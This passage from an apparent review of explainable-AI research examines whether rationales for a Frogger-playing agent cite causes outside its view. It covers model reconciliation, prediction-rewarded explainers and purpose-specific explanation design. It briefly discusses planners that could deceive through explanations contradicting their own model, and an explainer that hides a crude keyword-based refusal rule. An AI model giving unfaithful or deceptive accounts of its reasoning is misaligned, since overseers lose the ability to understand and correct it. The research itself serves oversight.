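In a second paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), the same researchers caution against calling these results a clear success. They had tried to measure actual understanding by asking people to name each system's strengths and weaknesses. However, people could draw different but defensible conclusions from the same information, so the accuracy of their criticisms was a weak measure. Some people also read only parts of the detailed accounts. The researchers worry about an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system more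 deeply than they do.

*Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people preferred detailed explanations even when they considered the details causally irrelevant. If Frogger viewers were similar, mentioning a distant log could have made a rationale more satisfying whether or not the log affected the move.

Blom and colleagues' own study suggests that there are limits to how much detail people want. They asked 123 members of the public and five industry experts to rate explanations from a system that detects events such as illegal fishing. All of the explanations described the system's real reasoning, but some left out more steps than others. Once the low-level logic was gone, people tended to prefer the fuller versions. They gave lower ratings to explanations full of common knowledge or unnecessary background,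 and the experts did not need the background at all. Whether the causes fitted together mattered most. However, these ratings measure satisfaction, and the causes in a false explanation can fit together too.

### What viewers think the machine can see

All 17 participants in Kulesza and colleagues' study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One had read the list of available features several times and still asked whether the recommender had access to the lyrics. After reading the list again, they decided it probably didn't.

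Listeners notice lyrics and a singer's tone, so they may have wrongly assumed that the machine used them too. People watching Frogger could have made the same mistake about distant logs.

The form of a rationale may encourage this. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorts the explanations that people expect from robots into types, one of which describes what the robot perceives but not how it perceives it. "A truck was coming" fits that type. The reader has to infer how the agent knew about the truck, and the easiest assumption is that it saw the truck on the same screen.

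Readers often infer more from an explanation than it states. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues cite their own user research on people who draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. For example, people who learn which change would have reversed a decision may wrongly infer how much each factor contributed to it. Similarly, a reader may take a Frogger rationale that mentions a distant truck as evidence of how far the agent can see, although the rationale does not state this.

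*Let people fail!* (2024) cites a finding by Matarese and colleagues that explanations based on common ground between a person and a robot can influence people more than accurate ones. The full board would seem like common ground to a viewer, even if the agent sees only a small part of it, so a rationale based on the full board may also be more influential than an accurate one.

Together, these findings suggest that people in the Frogger study may have assumed that the agent saw the whole board and grown more confident when the complete-view rationales confirmed this assumption. Only parts of this explanation of the results have direct support.

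| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People credit a machine with information that they have themselves | Kulesza and colleagues observed this in all 17 participants, but with music and not with vision |
| Frogger viewers thought the agent saw the whole board | Inference: the researchers did not ask them |
| A rationale about a distant object strengthens that belief | Inference |
| The belief makes people more confident in the agent | Inference: people had more confidence with the complete view, but its rationales also differed in detail and length |
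| The belief leads people to make wrong predictions | This follows if they rely on the belief, but the Frogger studies did not ask for predictions |

An experiment could examine the untested steps by varying what a rationale refers to while keeping its length the same. One group might read "I moved up because a truck was coming from far away", and another "I moved up because the square ahead of me was free". Half of each group would also learn that the agent sees only three squares in each direction.

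Everyone would then mark the squares they thought the agent could see, rate their confidence in the agent, and predict its move on a new board with and without a truck four squares away. If the account is right, people who read about the distant truck and don't know about the window should mark more squares, feel more confident, and more often expect the truck to change the move. If they feel more confident but mark the same squares as everyone else, reading about the truck must have raised their confidence for some other reason.

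## Can one system offer both faithful reasons and wider context?

A rationale can mention a truck that the frog never saw, as long as it doesn't present the truck as a reason for the frog's move. It is hard to build a system that keeps reasons separate from context, and to word its rationales so that readers can tell which is which. Designers could switch between the existing generators, write a new kind of rationale, train the explainer differently, or change the policy.

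### Switching between the generators

Ehsan and colleagues suggest treating the two generators as modules of one system. In a long-term companion robot, the focused-view generator would produce the rationale when a short, simple one is enough. The complete-view generator, or a hybrid, would do so when the robot has failed or done something unexpected.

Switching between the two generators fits what people in the preference study asked for, and it takes little extra work because both already exist. But the system needs to know when to switch. It can easily detect a collision, but whether a move is surprising depends on what the person expected, so the system would have to guess. Ehsan and colleagues offered the idea as a design lesson and did not test it.

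A more serious problem is that a false reason does the most harm after a failure. People have little use for the rationale for a routine hop up an empty road, but Ehsan and colleagues write that after a crash, people mainly use the report to fix the problem. Switching to the complete-view generator at that point would therefore introduce reasons that can cite things outside the policy's view just when someone is about to change the policy. Switching after a surprising move is no better, because participants wanted to understand unexpected moves from the robot's perspective, which does not include the full board.

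The complete view is still useful because it can include causes the agent could not see. If a truck from outside the window hit the frog, a focused-view rationale could mention it only by accident, but anyone trying to prevent another collision would need to know about it. The robot-failure studies support this, since people diagnosed faults better when they learned that an object was "hidden from view". After a failure, the explainer needs the wider view to report what the agent missed, but the agent's reasons still have to come from the information it received. Switching between views provides only one of these at a time. A hybrid might provide both, but Ehsan and colleagues do not describe how it would work.

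### Separating what the agent used from what it missed

Suppose the frog is about to enter a lane where a truck is four squares to the left and covers four squares per move. The frog sees only three squares in each direction, and it has learned to wait whenever it sees a truck in the next lane. It sees no truck, so it moves up and gets hit. The rationales below are invented.

| Form | Rationale | What a developer might try to fix |
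|---|---|---|
| Focused | "I moved up because the lane ahead was clear." | How the frog recognises a clear lane, which works |
| Complete | "I moved up to get across before the truck, but it was too fast." | How the frog estimates a truck's speed, which it never did |
| Two-part | "The frog moved up because it saw nothing in the next lane. A truck was four squares to the left, and the frog sees only three." | How far the frog sees |

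The focused-view rationale is faithful, but it looks like a mistake to a viewer who can see the truck. The complete-view rationale fits the video, but it leads the developer to look for an ability that the frog doesn't have. The two-part rationale is the longest, but it leads the developer to the right repair.

To write an explanation that offers both, the system needs access to the policy and a way to replay the game. It changes the visible facts one at a time, reruns the policy, and keeps those whose change alters the move. Only these facts may follow "because" in the explanation. The system then replays the collision, removing a different object outside the window each time, to see which ones affected the outcome.

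The second sentence can still mislead, because it suggests that the frog would have waited if it had seen the truck. This frog would have, but a frog with the crude rule from the earlier examples checks only the square ahead, so it would have moved up even with a wider window. The system can test for this by placing the truck three squares away and running the policy. If the frog still moves up, the rationale should mention that the frog doesn't check for approaching trucks at all.

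In simulated driving, a language model can run some of these experiments itself. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) give the model a record of what the car observed and a user's question. The model then tests changes in a simulator, such as removing a vehicle or making it turn at a certain time, and revises its explanation after each result. On ten driving scenarios, this improved the explanations' perceived correctness by at least 7.7% for all five language models tested, and predictions of the car's goal by 23% for four of them. A language model rated the explanations and made the predictions, so the benefit to people is unknown.

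Before this method could write two-part rationales, it would also need to check whether each cause it finds was in the agent's input. The method removes a vehicle from the start of the simulation, so removing a hidden truck could also change the traffic that the agent sees, as with the bunched cars.

### Correcting the listener's picture of the agent

Someone who sees the truck and assumes the frog sees it too has a wrong model of the frog. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that explanations should correct this kind of error. They call an explanation given only in terms of the agent's own model a "soliloquy" because it ignores what the listener believes.

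A model here consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The robot has a plan π* that is the cheapest in its own model. The listener has a different version of that model, in which the plan may look wasteful or impossible. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns the listener's version into a new model M̂, and it is complete if

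C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

where C(π*, M̂) is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model and C*(M̂) is the cost of the best plan there. A listener who accepts the corrections, and can plan as well as the robot, will agree that no other plan is cheaper.

In their example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks in its arm first. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan look right. But if they later learn that driving also requires a lowered body, the plan will seem to lack a step, because they don't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the body. A longer explanation that included this fact would have prevented the second misunderstanding.

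Frogger viewers are right about the board but wrong about what the frog could see, so an explanation should correct only their belief about the frog's view. "The frog could not see that truck" corrects it for one move, while "the frog sees only three squares in each direction" also covers the next truck. The second explanation is probably the most useful sentence an explainer could give them.

Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. Without this requirement, they point out, a planner could deceive people by giving explanations that contradict its own model. A rationale that cites the hidden truck as the frog's reason would break the requirement, because the truck was never in the frog's model. The Frogger generator isn't designed to deceive, but its listeners may still come to believe, falsely, that the frog was reacting to the truck.

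Model reconciliation shows why a plan was good given the robot's information, but not how the robot arrived at it, so it would make the crude rule look more sophisticated than it is. It also assumes the system has a copy of the listener's model, and the search for the shortest complete explanation can be slow. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

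### Do people understand such corrections?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with maps of a disaster site, where rubble had blocked some paths and opened others. In the first study, 22 people saw the robot's accurate map and a teammate's outdated one, and marked the corrections the teammate would need to understand the robot's route. Most marked every difference when they weren't asked to be brief, but only the differences that mattered for the route when asked to use as little information as possible.

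In the second study, 27 people with the outdated map judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested explanations were right in the great majority of cases, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

Unlike the Frogger ratings, this study tested understanding. However, anyone could ask for an explanation, so there was no comparison group without explanations. The robot's map was also correct, which made the extra trust reasonable. In the hidden truck case, the person has the better information, so a good explanation might reduce trust.

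Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, deal with a case much closer to the truck. Their wheelchair-mounted robot arm helps people with severe motor impairments. A user may ask why it can't grasp the "greenish cup" on the table. A language model matches the phrase to a mug the robot knows, searches the robot's list of currently located objects, and explains that the mug is missing from it. If the user insists that the mug is there, the system can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view or add the mug to the list.

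In tests with 40 recorded situations, each run three times, the system explained missing objects correctly every time. It was right 78.8% of the time when an action was blocked for another reason, such as a door the robot wrongly believed was closed. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet labelled "ikea_bagganas" that the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the score to 92.4%.

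Besch and colleagues also gave a vision-language model the image and the user's question without the robot's records, and the model did considerably worse on every test. An image doesn't show which objects the robot has recognised. These scores measure whether the explanations were correct, and Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

There is direct evidence that people understand a robot better when they can see the limit of its view. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to guess whether a robot could see the tools they needed from a table. People can see across more than 180 degrees, but this robot's camera covers about 54. Participants' guesses were right 66% of the time without help, and 95% of the time when a headset displayed virtual blocks on the table at the edges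 of the robot's view.

Only about half of the participants tried these blocks, and they did so after the other conditions. Practice may therefore have helped them a little, although they got no feedback on their guesses. People were about equally confident with and without the blocks, so their confidence did not reflect that a third of the unaided guesses were wrong.

A Frogger designer could do the same by drawing a frame around the squares the frog sees. The frame would need a label, because when Wang and colleagues displayed panels running from the robot's eyes to the table, some people took them for beams of light and thought the robot saw only what was inside them. Wording may also matter. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, cites evidence that people value some corrections more than others even when the corrections are equivalent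 in theory.

### Rewarding explanations that help people predict

An explainer could also learn from whether its readers can work out what the agent did. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train a language model this way:

1. The explainer receives the situation but not the agent's decision, and writes an analysis.
2. Other language models read the situation and the analysis, and give a probability for each possible decision.
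3. Training rewards the explainer when the agent's actual decision gets a high probability.

Hiding the decision stops the explainer from getting the reward by repeating the decision. Each sentence also has its own reward, equal to the change it makes in the probability of the actual decision. If the decision is "up", and the first sentence raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.9, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.4.

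The readers' probabilities contain errors, so Yang and colleagues train another model to filter them. Without this filter, accuracy fell by 7 to 12 percentage points. The method takes 14 to 30 hours on four high-end graphics processors, while training on example explanations alone takes an hour or less.

To test the result, GPT-4o read the explanations and inferred the decision.

| Task | Trained on examples alone | Best competing method | Rewarded for prediction |
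|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles | 58.2% | 72.2% | 76.4% |
| Professional exam questions | 68.9% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Maths problems | 66.7% | 76.3% | 80.4% |

The StarCraft result matters most here because the explainer described a separate agent and had a focused view. It received the agent's condition and the allies and enemies visible to that agent over four steps. Masking explicit mentions of the action lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, so the explanations contained more than the action's name.

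For the exam and maths questions, the decision to be inferred was the correct answer, so an explainer could do well by solving the problem. The same applies to the test with people, in which 45 participants inferred the answers to maths problems with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for the better of two competing methods. This result shows little about how well they would understand an agent.

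The reward also fails to penalize false reasons in Frogger, because readers predict the decision in the same situation that the explanation describes. If the frog steps right and the rationale cites a car on the left, a reader can infer the move whether or not the policy checks the left side. A rationale about a hidden truck could also earn the reward if the explainer had access to the full board. To penalize false reasons, the reward would have to depend on readers predicting the frog's move on a changed board, with the car or truck removed.

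Newer work on language models uses tests of this kind, much like the one Mayne and colleagues used to measure simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs the predictor not to simply assume that the other model will answer correctly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors.

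*Self-CTRL* (2026) also scores explanations by how well they support prediction. Its example is a model that refuses exactly those requests that contain the word "bomb". The rule is poor, but an auditor who reads it can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will accept. An explainer that chose the most sensible reason would cite the danger of explosives and hide the problem.

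### Widening the policy's view

If the policy received the whole board, the focused and complete views would be the same, and a rationale could cite any object on the board. But for an agent that learns a table, the number of rows grows quickly with the size of the view. Suppose each lane has at most one vehicle, which fills one square. In a window w squares wide and w lanes high, each lane can have a vehicle on any of its w squares or no vehicle, which gives w + 1 possibilities. The frog's own lane has only w, because no vehicle can be on the frog's square. The table therefore needs w(w + 1)ʷ⁻¹ rows.

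| Window | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| 3×3 | 48 |
| 5×5 | 6,480 |
| 7×7 | 1,835,008 |
| 9×9 | 900,000,000 |
| 13×13 | About 737 trillion |

Seeing one square further in every direction makes the 7×7 table about 490 times as large. The real game adds rows because several vehicles can share a lane, but many of the rows would never come up because traffic follows regular patterns. The agent still has to learn from experience in each situation that does occur.

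A designer who only wants the frog to notice the truck four squares to the side can widen the window sideways. A window nine squares wide and seven lanes high needs 9 million rows, about five times as many as the original. With retraining, the frog could learn to wait for that truck, and the rationale "I waited because a truck was coming" could then be faithful.

A neural network doesn't need the table because it treats similar boards alike, so it can take in the whole board more easily. But its reasons are harder to read, and it may receive information about an object without using it, as with the driving models that made little use of their cameras. Widening the view also produces a new policy, which may play differently and perhaps better, but can't explain why the frog got hit under the old one.

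### Matching the explanation to its purpose

Someone learning to play Frogger mostly wants to know whether a move was good, and the full board is the best source for that answer. The explainer can give "a truck was coming" as a reason for the learner to leave the lane, even if the policy moved the frog for another reason. A developer needs the policy's actual reason, and should treat even a convincing account of it as a hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues do this with language models. They do not count their system's written explanations as ground truth, and evaluate only against the measured results of experiments.

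| Purpose | What the explainer should see | What it may call the agent's reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The policy's input and internal values, plus the full state | Facts that alter the policy's choice when the developer changes them | Evidence: in simulated search and rescue, explainers with a model of the policy identified its strategy far more often |
| Safety oversight | The policy's input and its behaviour in many related situations | Facts that let an overseer predict what it will do in new situations | Argument, although tests with language models show that explanations can improve prediction |
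| Reporting a failure | The full state and a record of what the policy received | Only what the policy used, with anything it missed in a separate sentence | Evidence for including context and marking the limit of the view; argument for the two-part form |
| Teaching | The full state | Only what the policy used, with other good reasons for the move given as advice | Argument |
| Companionship | Whatever the person can see | Only what the policy used, with anything else presented as commentary | Evidence that people like wider context; argument for the limit on reasons |
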